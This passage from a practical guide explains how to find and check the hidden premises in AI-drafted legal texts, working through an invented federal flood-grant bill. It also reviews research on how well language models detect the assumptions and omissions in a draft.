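Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, two leading proponents of structured techniques whom Artner and colleagues quote, defend them by saying that a technique has "face validity" if it targets a known error in human thinking and appears to succeed. This isn't very convincing, since a devil's advocate also looks like a sensible cure for overconfidence. Gustafson argues more convincingly in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that structured work leaves a record others can review and learn from, even if the gains in accuracy are modest. A premise list has this benefit even if its author finds no more premises than an unaided reader would. Gustafson also claims that the discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgement, but a written record alone can't establish that.

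Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (2026) that bringing structured techniques closer to forecasting methods will improve analysts' judgments. This might also help with the shortage of evidence, because people can score forecasts against what happens.

The evidence for Assumption-Based Planning comes mostly from its developers. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judge theirs a success because planners found it useful. They identified 23 assumptions in the Army plan, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. Reviewing a sample of them later, they thought that only the implicit ones were arguably important. Dewar adds that a typical application finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and open to doubt. In late 2000,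 his team told one manufacturer that its plans seemed to depend on the economy continuing to boom. The head of planning was surprised, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. These cases show that the method can find such premises, but without a comparison group they can't show that an ordinary careful review would have missed them.

Perspective-based reading has had proper trials. In 1994 and 1995, Basili and colleagues tested it on professional software developers at NASA, with 12 in a pilot and 14 in the main run. The developers looked for planted defects in specifications for a cash machine, a parking garage and NASA flight software. They worked alone, and the researchers then combined their results into imaginary teams of three, counting a defect as found if any member had found it. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if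 the method had no effect:

| Run and documents | Usual method | Perspective-based reading | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 pilot, general | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| 1994 pilot, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| 1995, general | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

The 1995 results are encouraging, but every developer used the usual method first and perspective-based reading two days later. Basili and colleagues acknowledge that this order mixes any benefit from practice with the effect of the method. On the general documents in 1995, the average reader found only 24.6% of the defects with the usual method and 32.1% with the new one. A single reader missed about two-thirds of the defects even with the method that seemed to help, which is a strong reason to show the draft to someone else.

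However, Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, later combined the available experiments and found no clear positive effect. Teams using the method on specifications did better than teams with no set method but worse than teams with checklists, and there were strong signs of researcher bias. An earlier experiment that Basili and colleagues describe found checklists no better than unguided reading, so it is also unclear whether checklists help.

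Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, tested whether readers with different perspectives find different defects, as the method assumes. They assigned 30 graduate students to read as a user, a tester or a designer, and found no significant difference in which defects the groups found or how many. Their simulations suggested that the sample was large enough to detect fairly small differences. The benefit may come from having a task to do, whoever the reader pretends to be. If so, the host's list and the officer's letter matter more in the fifth step than the change of role.

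None of these trials used a by-law, and a planted defect in a specification isn't always a hidden premise. The trials support giving readers a specific task and using more than one reader, but they give little reason to insist on these exact six steps. A council that already has a good checklist could reasonably add just the negation test to it.

### When a short version will do

Artner and colleagues heard in almost all their interviews that many intelligence analysts consider structured techniques too time-consuming, especially when deadlines are short. Supporters reply that using them early saves time later in editing and coordination. Both could be right, since an hour of this work might prevent months of litigation over a by-law but would be mostly wasted on a meeting summary.

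There are no timings for the full procedure. In the NASA pilot, only one of the 12 developers took more than two hours over a document, and the main documents were 16 to 27 pages long. Two hours is therefore a plausible guess for a medium-length draft. The earlier calculation of expected cost can show when this is worth paying for. Raising the chance of catching an error by d saves

f × d × (s − r),

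where f is the share of drafts with the error, s is the cost if nobody catches it and r is the cost of repair. With the same invented figures as before for a false premise about legal powers (5%, $50,000 and $1,000), the saving is $2,450 × d. If the reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, the full procedure pays for itself once it raises the chance of a catch by about 8 percentage points. For an internal memo where a missed error costs $2,000 and a repair costs $100, the saving could never exceed $95. Two hours of review would lose money even if it caught everything, but ten minutes would be worthwhile if it raised the chance by about 18 points.

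The full procedure is therefore best for texts that bind people, are hard to reverse, or will serve as a template. It also suits texts on unfamiliar subjects, such as the council's first by-law in an area. Dewar says his method adds little when the world is stable, so the annual renewal of a well-understood rule usually needs less. He also warns that organisations forget the assumptions behind plans that work, which is a reason to run the full procedure on an old rule occasionally.

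For a shorter check, the reviewer can note the jurisdiction, readers and decision before reading, apply the negation test to the main recommendation, and search the draft for the word "existing" and for duties placed on named bodies. The University of Iowa (2026) suggests questions to ask an AI tool about work documents that would also fit here, including what someone outside the writer's unit would need explained, but a colleague from another department can answer that one from experience.

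If the short version of the procedure reveals a premise that the draft depends on but nobody can confirm, the reviewer should do the full procedure. For example, an email proposing a date for a public consultation may look routine, but the date is only valid if it meets any minimum notice period set by law.

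## Checking the premises and deciding what to do

A lawyer can check some premises on the list in a few minutes, such as the notice period for a consultation. Others may take days, and some can't be looked up at all. Before starting, the reviewer needs to know what would settle each premise, which ones to check first, and what she can do with the draft if a premise turns out to be false or can't be settled.

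### What settles each kind of premise

To check a premise about law, the reviewer needs the text in force on the relevant date, the definitions that apply to it, and the source of any power it relies on. A news article or a summary can help her find these, but it can't replace them.

US federal grant rules show why the date matters. In May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, proposed a rewrite of the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide framework for managing grants. The target effective date was 1 October, according to the National Law Review's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026). A memo written in July could reasonably have told charities to prepare for that date. But on 2 September the president signed a stopgap spending law that funds the government until 11 December and, as Nonprofit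 Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports, blocks OMB from finishing the rewrite. After that, a reviewer who confirmed only that the proposal existed would have approved an outdated memo.

A reviewer also needs to check the source of the power. The Uniform Guidance binds grant recipients only when an agency adopts it through its own regulations, so "Recipients must follow the Uniform Guidance" assumes that the agency in question has done so. The proposal would make the text binding across the government, but Senate Democrats argued in July that OMB lacks the statutory authority to make these changes. If OMB finishes the rule, a reviewer may have to record both that it is in force and that its legal basis is disputed.

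For the holiday-flat by-law, she would read the current licensing act, including its definitions. A section that lets "the authority" set penalties doesn't give the town that power if the act defines "the authority" as the county.

To check a premise about the audience, the reviewer needs evidence about the people the text binds or informs. Sometimes records are enough, but if they aren't, she can give the clause to a few hosts without explaining it and ask what they would have to do, and by when. If a woman who advertises her spare room on a card in a shop window answers "nothing", the premise that hosts will understand the word "advertisement" is false for at least one of them.

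A trial reading is better at showing that a clause is unclear than at confirming that it is clear. If one host in five would misread a clause, the chance that every host in the trial reads it correctly is about 51% with three hosts (0.8³) and about 11% with ten. A public consultation reaches more people, but they may not respond usefully. US agencies must invite comments on new forms, and the Niskanen Center, a think tank that criticises the current rules, argues that these comment periods rarely produce meaningful input.

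The reviewer checks premises about constraints against the budget, the calendar and the office that would do the work. She looks for a budget line with an amount and a year, because an official who says "there's money for that" may be thinking of last year's. She writes out the calendar backwards from the deadline, including every step that has a minimum length. She asks the responsible office about staffing because a council leader who promises inspections may not know whether the team's only inspector has any free days.

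### Which premises to check first

The reviewer ranks premises by what would fail if they were false and by how doubtful they are. The premise that the council has the power to fine ranks high on both counts, while the premise that it will still exist next year is too certain to need checking. A premise is more doubtful if its truth varies from place to place, if the law on it changed recently, or if the model added it without support in the request.

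She doesn't need exact scores, but rough numbers can help her decide the order of work. Suppose a false premise about the power to fine would cost $50,000. The reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that it is false, and a proper answer would take ten hours of research. Another premise, that the council meets before the by-law's start date, would also cost $50,000 if false. She puts that chance at only 5%, but she can check the meeting calendar in 15 minutes. Multiplying the chance by the cost and dividing by the time gives

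0.30 × $50,000 ÷ 10 = $1,500 per hour

for the power to fine, and

0.05 × $50,000 ÷ 0.25 = $10,000 per hour

for the meeting date. She should look at the calendar first, even though the power to fine is the more serious doubt and still needs the ten hours.

Some premises, if false, also make others irrelevant. If the council can't require hosts to register, nobody needs to know whether seven days is long enough for them to update their advertisements. A premise that could end the whole project should usually be checked before those that affect only its details.

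### What to do with each premise

If the reviewer can settle a premise by checking a source before the text goes out, she should. If she can't, her next step depends partly on the kind of document. Advice can state the premise: "This recommendation assumes that the licensing act lets the council fine hosts. Nobody has confirmed this." The committee then knows what it is relying on. The same sentence would be useless in a by-law, because a host who receives a penalty notice needs to know whether she owes the money.

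Binding text can instead be conditional. A by-law could provide that the duty to register begins when the council opens its online register, so the town no longer depends on the software being ready by January. This works only if the people it binds can tell whether the condition has been met. Hosts would not know whether a rule such as "Hosts must register if the council has sufficient staff" applied to them.

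Some premises are choices that research cannot settle. For example, the official who asked for the draft, or the council, should decide whether tenants who sublet have to register. The reviewer should put the question to them and explain the consequences of each answer.

If a premise turns out to be false, she has to redraft the text or reject it. Redrafting makes sense when the draft's aim can still be met another way. A council that can't fine hosts might still be able to refuse them a parking permit, and a by-law could use that power instead. She should reject the draft when nearly every clause depends on the false premise, as with the childcare bill written as a tax credit for families who owe no tax.

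### When checking costs too much

Lawyers can't always afford to verify everything. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams lists five options for a lawyer who finds verification costly. Suppose a client owns holiday flats in 12 US states and wants a memo on the penalties in each, and reading each state's law properly takes three hours. She could:

1. Decline the task.
2. Do it without the AI tool.
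3. Split up the task and use the tool only for parts where she knows how well it performs and can check the result, such as putting the penalties she has found into a table.
4. Use the tool for the whole memo and verify all of it, which would take about 36 hours.
5. Use the tool, verify what she can, accept the remaining risk and certify the work.

Williams says her professional duties permit all of these, although some could still expose her to liability. Those duties don't permit her to rely on the tool with no verification or review.

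Partial verification is probably the most tempting choice, and the least clear. Williams writes that the lawyer accepts the remaining risk, but the client may pay the penalty, so the lawyer should tell him what she left unchecked. If she says, "I have read the statutes for the four states where you own most of your flats, and the other eight are unverified," he can decide whether to pay for the remaining 24 hours. She can't leave some things unchecked, however. Where New York's model rule applies, for example, checking a sample of the citations in a filing wouldn't be enough.

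A premise list makes it more practical to split the task or verify only part of the memo, because it divides the memo into claims she can check separately. Without one, "partly verified" may only mean that she read from the start and checked what she could before running out of time.

### The verification-value paradox

An AI tool is of little use if checking its output takes as much time as the tool saves. Yuvaraj's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) argues that this will often happen in legal practice: as AI makes work more efficient, the need to verify its output by hand grows correspondingly, so the net value is often negligible. His shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), calls this a hypothesis. Whether it holds depends heavily on the stakes. Above the Law, a legal news site, quotes his remark that "the more important the output,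 the more important it is to verify its accuracy".

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, replies that there is no paradox because verifying is already the lawyer's job. It argues that lawyers also check junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that editing a decent first draft is faster than writing one from scratch. It fairly criticizes Yuvaraj for having no measurements of how long lawyers spend on these tasks, although it gives no timings of its own.

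Much of the disagreement depends on what "verify" includes. Here are invented hours for one legal memo:

| Work | No AI tool | AI draft, cited sources checked | AI draft, all research redone | AI draft, doubtful premises checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Writing, or prompting and editing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Making a premise list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Checking cited sources | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
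| Total | 8 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

The critique is right about the time spent checking cited sources, which is the same in every column. But a lawyer who writes her own memo also finds contrary cases during her research. If a model writes it, she has to do that research afterwards or go without it. If she redoes all of it, she saves only one hour, which is close to Yuvaraj's prediction. A lawyer who commented on the critique similarly said that the burden comes as much from what AI leaves out as from what it includes.

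Checking only the doubtful premises saves three hours in this example, but it could miss a premise that isn't on the list. We don't know whether real memos look like this. The paradox hardly applies to a low-stakes email, because nobody would have spent five hours researching it anyway.

People may also skip the checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) presents law as a field where people keep verifying despite the work involved, because sanctions and malpractice claims make skipping it worse. This is too optimistic about lawyers as a whole, since Williams cites a database of more than 2,293 incidents involving fictitious cases. Fear of sanctions is also likely to make lawyers check citations more carefully than premises. A congressional staffer who leaves Washington DC out of a grant programme doesn't face court sanctions for the omission.

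### An invented bill: grants to "each State"

The following bill is invented. It is based on the problem that The Next Web relayed from Politico, of AI-drafted bills that count only the 50 states. Suppose a staffer asks a model for a bill to fund flood-warning equipment, and the model writes:

> (a) The Secretary of Commerce shall make grants totaling $100,000,000 for flood-warning equipment, and each State shall receive an equal share.
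>
> (b) A State shall apply for a grant not later than 60 days after the date of enactment of this Act.

The model also writes a summary for the press, which includes the sentence "Each State will receive $2 million." The reviewer follows the procedure for making a premise list and ends up with five items:

- "State" covers every government that the member of Congress wants to fund (subsection (a)).
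- Congress has provided the $100 million, or this bill does (subsection (a)).
- The Commerce Department can lawfully collect applications within 60 days of enactment (subsection (b)).
- Every eligible government will apply (the summary).
- State flood offices can prepare an application in the time they have (subsection (b)).

The equal split isn't on the list, because the bill states it openly. The member may still want to reconsider giving Wyoming as much as California.

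### Who counts as a State

The bill doesn't define "State", but the summary shows that the model counted 50 of them, because $100 million divided by $2 million is 50. Federal law has no single definition to settle the matter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2021) for the Uniform Guidance warns that statutes and regulations for particular programmes may define terms differently, and they do define "State" differently.

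The U.S. Code's *State defined*, a section of an education law, covers the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for one public-welfare programme add the US Virgin Islands and Guam. The Code of Federal Regulations' *State*, from a set of rules for Defense Department grants, also includes American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. The choice changes what everybody gets:

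| Who counts as a State | Recipients | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 states | 50 | $2,000,000 |
| Adding DC and Puerto Rico | 52 | $1,923,077 |
| Adding the US Virgin Islands and Guam | 54 | $1,851,852 |
| Adding American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands | 56 | $1,785,714 |

If the money is split among 56 recipients instead of 50, about $10.7 million goes to DC and the five territories, and each of the 50 states gets about $214,000 less. A member may well want this, but she should know about it before she promises $2 million in a press release.

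Copying an existing definition would be quick, but it can bring in new premises. The definition in *31 USC 6201* still lists the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands, which ended in 1994. The Defense Department definition includes "any agency or instrumentality" of a state other than local governments. That is useful in rules about how recipients manage their money, but in this bill it could let a state's emergency agency and its public university each claim to be a "State" entitled to an equal share.

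Federal law often treats tribal nations separately from states, and the federal audit law, *31 USC 7501*, defines "Indian tribe" as its own term. Adding tribes to the definition of "State" would greatly change the programme. There are more than 570 federally recognised tribes, so equal shares for all of them and the other 56 governments would be only about $160,000 each. A set-aside would be more practical. If the bill reserved 5% for tribes, for example, they would share $5 million and each of the other 56 recipients would get about $1.70 million. The reviewer has to ask whether the member wants this, because she can't find the answer in a database.

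### Whether there is any money

Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation sets up the programme and often names the amount that Congress may later provide. An appropriation lets the agency spend the money. Under 31 U.S.C. § 1301(d), a law makes an appropriation only if it specifically states that it does.

The invented bill orders the Secretary to make grants but contains no appropriation, so the reviewer has to check whether another law provides the money. The stopgap law of September 2026 keeps agencies funded at 2026 levels, but this programme didn't exist in 2026, so that law probably provides nothing for it either. As written, the bill would require the Secretary to grant $100 million that the department doesn't have.

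The application deadline makes this worse. If the bill became law on 1 November 2026, applications would be due on 31 December. The stopgap runs out on 11 December, but Congress could easily pass another one. States might then have to apply before anyone knew whether the programme would have any money.

### Whether 60 days is long enough

The Paperwork Reduction Act limits how federal agencies collect information from the public. The Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024) explains that the Act generally applies when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or bodies outside the federal government, including states. An application form for 50 states passes that threshold.

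The agency must publish a notice and take comments for 60 days before it submits the form for approval, as the Office of Management and Budget's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995) confirms. The Act, in the U.S. Code, then requires OMB to allow at least 30 more days for comments and gives it 60 days to decide. These periods are still in use. For example, the firearms agency ATF lists comment periods from 22 July to 21 September 2026 and from 22 September to 22 October.

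The grant rules in the Code of Federal Regulations also advise agencies to keep applications open for at least 60 days, although they may change this. That advice alone would use up the bill's whole 60 days. If the department had a new form ready on the day of enactment, the normal calendar would be:

| Step | Days after enactment |
|---|---|
| Department publishes its first notice | 0 |
| First comment period ends and the form goes to OMB | 60 |
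| Applications are due under the bill | 60 |
| OMB can approve the form | 90 |
| OMB's time to decide runs out | 120 |
| Applications close after 60 days | 150 to 180 |

Applications would thus be due on the day OMB received the form, at least a month before the department could use it.

The department may still be able to meet the deadline. If it can use a form that OMB has already approved, with no new questions, it may not need a new clearance. It could also ask for emergency approval, which lasts up to 180 days. One ground for emergency approval is that normal clearance would probably make the agency miss a statutory deadline, so the bill's own 60-day limit could help justify the request. The agency head must also find that the collection is essential to the agency's mission. Congress could also use the bill to exempt the form from clearance, as it has occasionally done for other collections.

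The right entry in the premise list is therefore "false under the normal procedure, possibly true with an approved form, emergency approval or an exemption". A reviewer who wrote only "false" would overstate her findings, and the member might drop a deadline despite having good reasons for it.

### Ranking the premises and correcting the bill

The reviewer now puts the premises in order:

| Premise | What fails if it is false | Doubt | Remedy |
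|---|---|---|---|
| Congress has provided the money | Every grant | High | Redraft, and ask the member how she wants to fund it |
| "State" covers everyone the member wants to fund | Grants to those left out, and the promised amount | High | Ask the member, then define the term |
| The department can collect applications within 60 days | The first round of grants | High | Redraft the deadline |
| Every eligible government applies | The promised amount | Moderate | Redraft to cover unclaimed shares |
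| State offices can prepare in time | Grants to those that miss the deadline | Unknown | Ask several offices, including small ones |

The premise about money comes first because the others hardly matter without funding. The meaning of "State" ranks above the deadline because an emergency approval might solve a problem with the deadline, but only Congress could add a government that the law leaves out.

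Suppose the member chooses to include DC and all five territories, leaves tribal nations for a separate bill, and accepts that Congress will have to appropriate the money later. The corrected text might be:

> (a) In this section, "State" means each of the 50 States, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, the United States Virgin Islands, Guam, American Samoa, and the Northern Mariana Islands.
>
> (b) The Secretary of Commerce shall divide the amount appropriated under subsection (d) equally among the States that apply on time, as grants for flood-warning equipment.
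>
> (c) The Secretary shall publish an application form not later than 180 days after the date on which amounts are first appropriated under subsection (d). A State shall apply not later than 60 days after the Secretary publishes the form.
>
> (d) There is authorized to be appropriated $100,000,000 for fiscal year 2027 to carry out this section, to remain available until expended.

The summary should change too: "If Congress provides the full amount and every eligible government applies, each will receive about $1.79 million."

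Several of these changes remove a premise instead of confirming it. The application deadline now runs from the form's publication, so it no longer matters whether OMB takes 30 days or 60. If only 50 governments apply, subsection (b) gives each $2 million and leaves nothing unclaimed.

The corrected text has its own premises, and the reviewer should run the negation test on those too. The last words of subsection (d) address one she found this way. If Congress appropriated the money on 11 December 2026 and the department used all of its 180 days, applications would close around 8 August 2027. The department would then have about seven weeks to make every grant before a one-year appropriation expired at the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. She still has to ask the Commerce Department whether 180 days is enough to prepare and clear the form, and a legislative lawyer would probably find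 more premises to check.

### What to record

For each premise, the reviewer should write down the part of the draft that needs it, what she checked it against, what she found, and what she left open. She should also note her name, the date, and the edition of any legal text. Part of her record for the grant bill might be:

| Premise | Checked against | Found | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress has provided the money | The draft; a news report on the stopgap law of 2 September 2026 | No appropriation in the draft; probably none in the stopgap | Read the stopgap law itself; check the next spending law |
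| "State" covers everyone the member wants to fund | Definitions in two statutes and two regulations; the member's reply | Definitions vary; the member wants DC and all five territories | Tribal nations, which the member wants in a separate bill |
| The department can collect applications within 60 days | Paperwork Reduction Act, official copy of 12 March 2026 | At least 90 days for a new form under the normal procedure | Whether the department has a form it can reuse |

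The column for what she left open matters most to the next person, because a list of completed checks can look like a complete review. Williams warns that written policies are easy to audit but can produce "the illusion of diligence", and a column of ticks would have the same problem. A colleague who reads "Checked: yes" can't tell whether the reviewer read the statute or a blog post about it.

She should also distinguish "I found no appropriation" from "there is no appropriation". With the first, a colleague can see that the answer depends on where she looked, and he can look elsewhere. If she relied on a person, she should record who it was and exactly what they confirmed. Someone at the Commerce Department who emails that "180 days should be fine" might mean the time to write the form, not the time to get it through OMB.

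Some entries need a review date. The entry on money should be checked again by 11 December, when the stopgap expires, even if the bill has not changed.

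## Using a second model to look for hidden premises

Listing and checking premises can take hours, so a reviewer may want a model to do part of the work. The model can be a different product from the one that wrote the draft, or the same one in a new conversation. For the holiday-flat by-law, the reviewer could ask the drafting model to list the assumptions it made. She could also give the draft to another model and ask, "What is missing?" Or she could write specific statements, such as "The licensing act lets the council set penalties by by-law", and have a model check each one against the act.

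The best experiments on these uses involved computer programs, notes of medical consultations and word lists. Their results show fairly consistently what models do well, but we can only infer that the same holds for a by-law.

### Asking a model what it assumed

Programmers leave gaps in their requests, just as officials do. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of a request to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o wrote seven lines of code that return the positions of the two numbers instead of the numbers themselves, and an empty list if there is no such pair, though the request specified neither behavior.

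Wu calls something an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and another choice would also have satisfied the request but made the program behave differently. To find these assumptions, the system gives a model the request and the finished code, and asks for every decision the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative for each. The model doesn't need access to the original reasons for those decisions, so one model can do this for another model's draft.

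The system sorts the assumptions into six categories. The last column of this table suggests counterparts in the by-law, which are not from the paper:

| Category | Share of tasks | Example in code | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 86% | The list is not empty | Every host has an address in the town |
| Error policy | 81% | Return an empty list if there is no answer | What happens to an incomplete form |
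| Performance | 76% | Use a faster method that needs more memory | Whether to inspect every flat or a sample |
| Data format | 75% | Return positions, not numbers | Whether the register lists owners or flats |
| Persistence | 4% | Keep user accounts only in temporary memory | How long the council keeps records |
| Security | 3% | Protect passwords with a weak method | Who can see hosts' home addresses |

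The test used 180 short programming tasks with 676 assumptions. Wu scored each model by F1, which combines the share of the listed assumptions that the model found with the share of its proposals that were right, and has a maximum of 1. The best open-source result was 0.816, from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite combined, when a proposal only had to be in the right category. That score fell to 0.662 when the proposal had to name the same decision as the listed assumption. The stricter score matters more to a reviewer, because knowing only that a draft assumes something about penalties doesn't tell her what to look up.

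GPT-4o scored higher (0.884 and 0.806), but it had written the reference list. Two developers, including Wu, checked the list for only 30 of the tasks. The scores therefore mostly measure agreement with GPT-4o, and missing an assumption that GPT-4o had overlooked in the other 150 tasks could not lower any score.

In a preliminary run on 30 tasks, the full instruction scored 0.59, asking the model to list its assumptions scored 0.41, and asking what questions it would have put to the user before coding scored 0.37. Examining the finished draft seems to work better than asking in advance, but the comparison isn't quite fair because GPT-4o had used the same full instruction to produce the reference list.

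The models made errors that anyone who has reviewed a by-law will recognize. They missed assumptions that no specific word signaled, such as a line that keeps user accounts only in temporary memory. They also reported assumptions that weren't there, such as a rule that login tokens expire after an hour.

Results are likely to be weaker on legal text. The programs averaged about 11 lines, and none of the six categories covers jurisdiction, legal powers or readers. More importantly, Wu's definition covers choices, but many legal premises are facts about the world. A model that drafts a £500 penalty instead of a warning letter has made a choice, but whether the licensing act allows penalties is a fact. A list of choices would probably still include the penalty, which might lead the reviewer to ask whether the act allows it.

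Corrections are also easier to test in code. When a user changed an assumption, Wu's system rewrote only the lines connected with it. The edits were small, but only 83.3% of the revised programs were still valid code, compared with 100% for the other methods. Usually the change had broken something elsewhere. Changing a definition in a legal draft can also break another clause, but there is no compiler to detect the error. For example, if the council redefines "host" to include tenants who sublet, the clause that sends notices to "the owner" may stop working.

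### Asking what is missing

*AbsenceBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Fu and colleagues, gives a model the original and the edited version of a document. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, models found insertions with F1 scores between 86.2% and 99.5%, depending on the type of text, but scored 56.9% lower on average on deletions. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of a text to the others, because it can't relate anything to text that isn't there. Marking where text had been removed recovered much of the loss, but a reviewer can't do this without already knowing where the gaps are.

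If she has both versions of a document, she doesn't need a model, because ordinary comparison software will show every deletion. A new by-law has no complete original to compare it with, so she needs another way to find what it leaves out.

Fox and colleagues studied a problem closer to hers. Medical software now turns recorded consultations into notes, and a second model, called a judge, often checks each note against the transcript. The researchers repaired and verified a set of notes, then removed one fact from some copies and added or altered something in others. The main test had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 clean ones.

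Their first measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its own clean version, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. They tried eight versions of the judge, varying whether it was told to look for missing information, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and how many times they asked it. Across these versions, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

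In practice nobody has the clean version, so it is more useful to compare how often the judge flags flawed notes with how often it flags sound ones. The two yes/no judges told to look for omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the clean notes. The judges that gave scores raised fewer false alarms, though the best of them caught only 8.3% of the omissions.

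Better instructions helped a little. One judge's instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line did not help, but telling the judge to report omissions raised its hit rate from 13.1% to 25.6%, while its false alarm rate stayed at 12.1%.

The result depends partly on the model. All of these judges used a GPT model with reasoning (text a model generates to work through a problem before answering) switched off. When Fox and colleagues gave one of the prompts to a Gemini model, it caught 19.1% to 20.5% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9% to 3.6%. That model could not run without reasoning, so the improvement may come from the different model or from the reasoning. Asking "what is missing?" can therefore catch some omissions, but even this model missed about four in five.

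### Checking one statement at a time

Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the task. In their main method, one step lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removes weak items and grades the rest by importance. The judge then checks whether the note contains each remaining fact, and the method flags the note if any critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%.

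A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check them caught 36.9% at 6.2%, for about a tenth of the cost when each consultation had one note. It needed reasoning switched on, and the figure comes from a majority vote over three runs. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes, of which 200 lack a fact. At these rates it would get:

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed notes caught | 49 | 74 |
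| Flawed notes missed | 151 | 126 |
| Sound notes flagged by mistake | 22 | 50 |

The single prompt catches more, but the only flag it gives is a score below 10. The longer method identifies the missing fact, so the reader doesn't have to search the whole note.

On a smaller set of notes, giving the ordinary judge a list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. About a third of the gain came from having the list, and the rest from answering it item by item. Averaging the verdicts lost much of this gain, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. A reviewer who asks for an overall completeness score on a by-law would probably miss the one omission she needed to find.

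The lead author is affiliated with Composo, a company, and the judges tested include one that the team uses in its own production evaluation. The company may benefit if people conclude that ordinary judges are inadequate, although the team has released its benchmark and every judgement for others to check. The researchers also set both methods' rules for flagging a note after seeing results. The single prompt's rule then failed on real notes from commercial products because it flagged too many that a separate panel had found nothing wrong with, and it was usable again only with a new threshold. An office that copies the method should expect to tune it on its own documents.

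The benchmark may also favour the winning method, since the researchers built both around lists of facts from the transcript. They answer that a cruder fact-checking method, with different prompts and its own list, scored about as well on paired discrimination. A doctor also agreed with the longer method on all ten notes where it and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The doctor did not know which judge had produced which output, but was one of the paper's authors.

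### Why models judge better than they list

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, separate the two skills more cleanly. They showed a model 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The model either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fit. Because a short program can compute the right answer, no model had to grade another. The F1 scores for three of the models were:

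| Model | Judging each word | Listing the words | Listing with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.769 | 0.483 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.932 | 0.673 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.961 | 0.881 | 0.964 |

The same gap appeared in smaller Qwen2.5 models and in models from the Qwen3, Llama, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma families, although not every model was run on every test.

Reasoning nearly removed the gap here, presumably because the model could apply the rule to one word after another before answering. But no simple rule generates all the premises of a by-law. Finding them is more like the task in which models wrote tests for a program from a description in prose and examples. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8's score on that task rose from 0.650 to 0.864, still below its score for judging programs directly. GPT-5.1 did not improve. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer shouldn't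 assume that reasoning will produce a complete list of premises.

Having another model review the list doesn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues report that models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewing model is therefore likely to cross out "The council will exist next year" without adding the missing premise about the power to fine. The physicians in Biro's study, by contrast, caught omissions about as often as other errors.

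The models also invented requirements in the tests they wrote, so many tests rejected correct programs. Chen and colleagues discarded any set of tests that rejected a program already known to be correct. This cut wrongful rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less for programs similar to those the researchers had used, but only 5% to 39% of the test sets passed this filter. A council could similarly try a model-written checklist on a by-law that has worked for years. If the checklist flags several fatal gaps in the by-law, the checklist is probably at fault.

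### Limits of a model-made list

In the medical tests, the transcript contained every fact that the note should have recorded. For a by-law, the equivalent of the transcript is the request and the supporting file. If the official wrote in an email that tenants who sublet should register, a model can list that instruction and check whether the draft carries it out. But if nobody wrote down that the council has no power to fine, that fact is missing from both the file and the draft, so no list made from the file will include it.

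Even when a fact is on the list, the check can miss its omission if the draft mentions the fact somewhere else. When Fox and colleagues removed a fact from its proper place but left it restated under another heading, the single prompt flagged 4 of 57 notes and the longer method flagged none. Suppose the definition of "host" leaves out tenants who sublet, but a later clause on advertising mentions them. A model asked whether the by-law covers subletting tenants might find the later clause and answer yes. It is better to ask whether the definition in clause 2 includes them.

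A second model may also share the first one's default. In Wang and Suresh's audit, models told to give one answer to an English question mostly chose American rules, whether their developers were in the United States or China. Switching from an American model to a Chinese one would therefore do little to reveal that default.

Wu's results suggest that a second model still adds something. Alone, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B found assumptions in the right categories 75.3% of the time and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 73.2%. Combined, they reached 82.3%. If their misses were unrelated, the combination would have found about 93% (1 − 0.247 × 0.268). Some of the shortfall may come from both models missing the same assumptions, but the combined system also dropped items with low confidence, so we can't tell from these figures how much.

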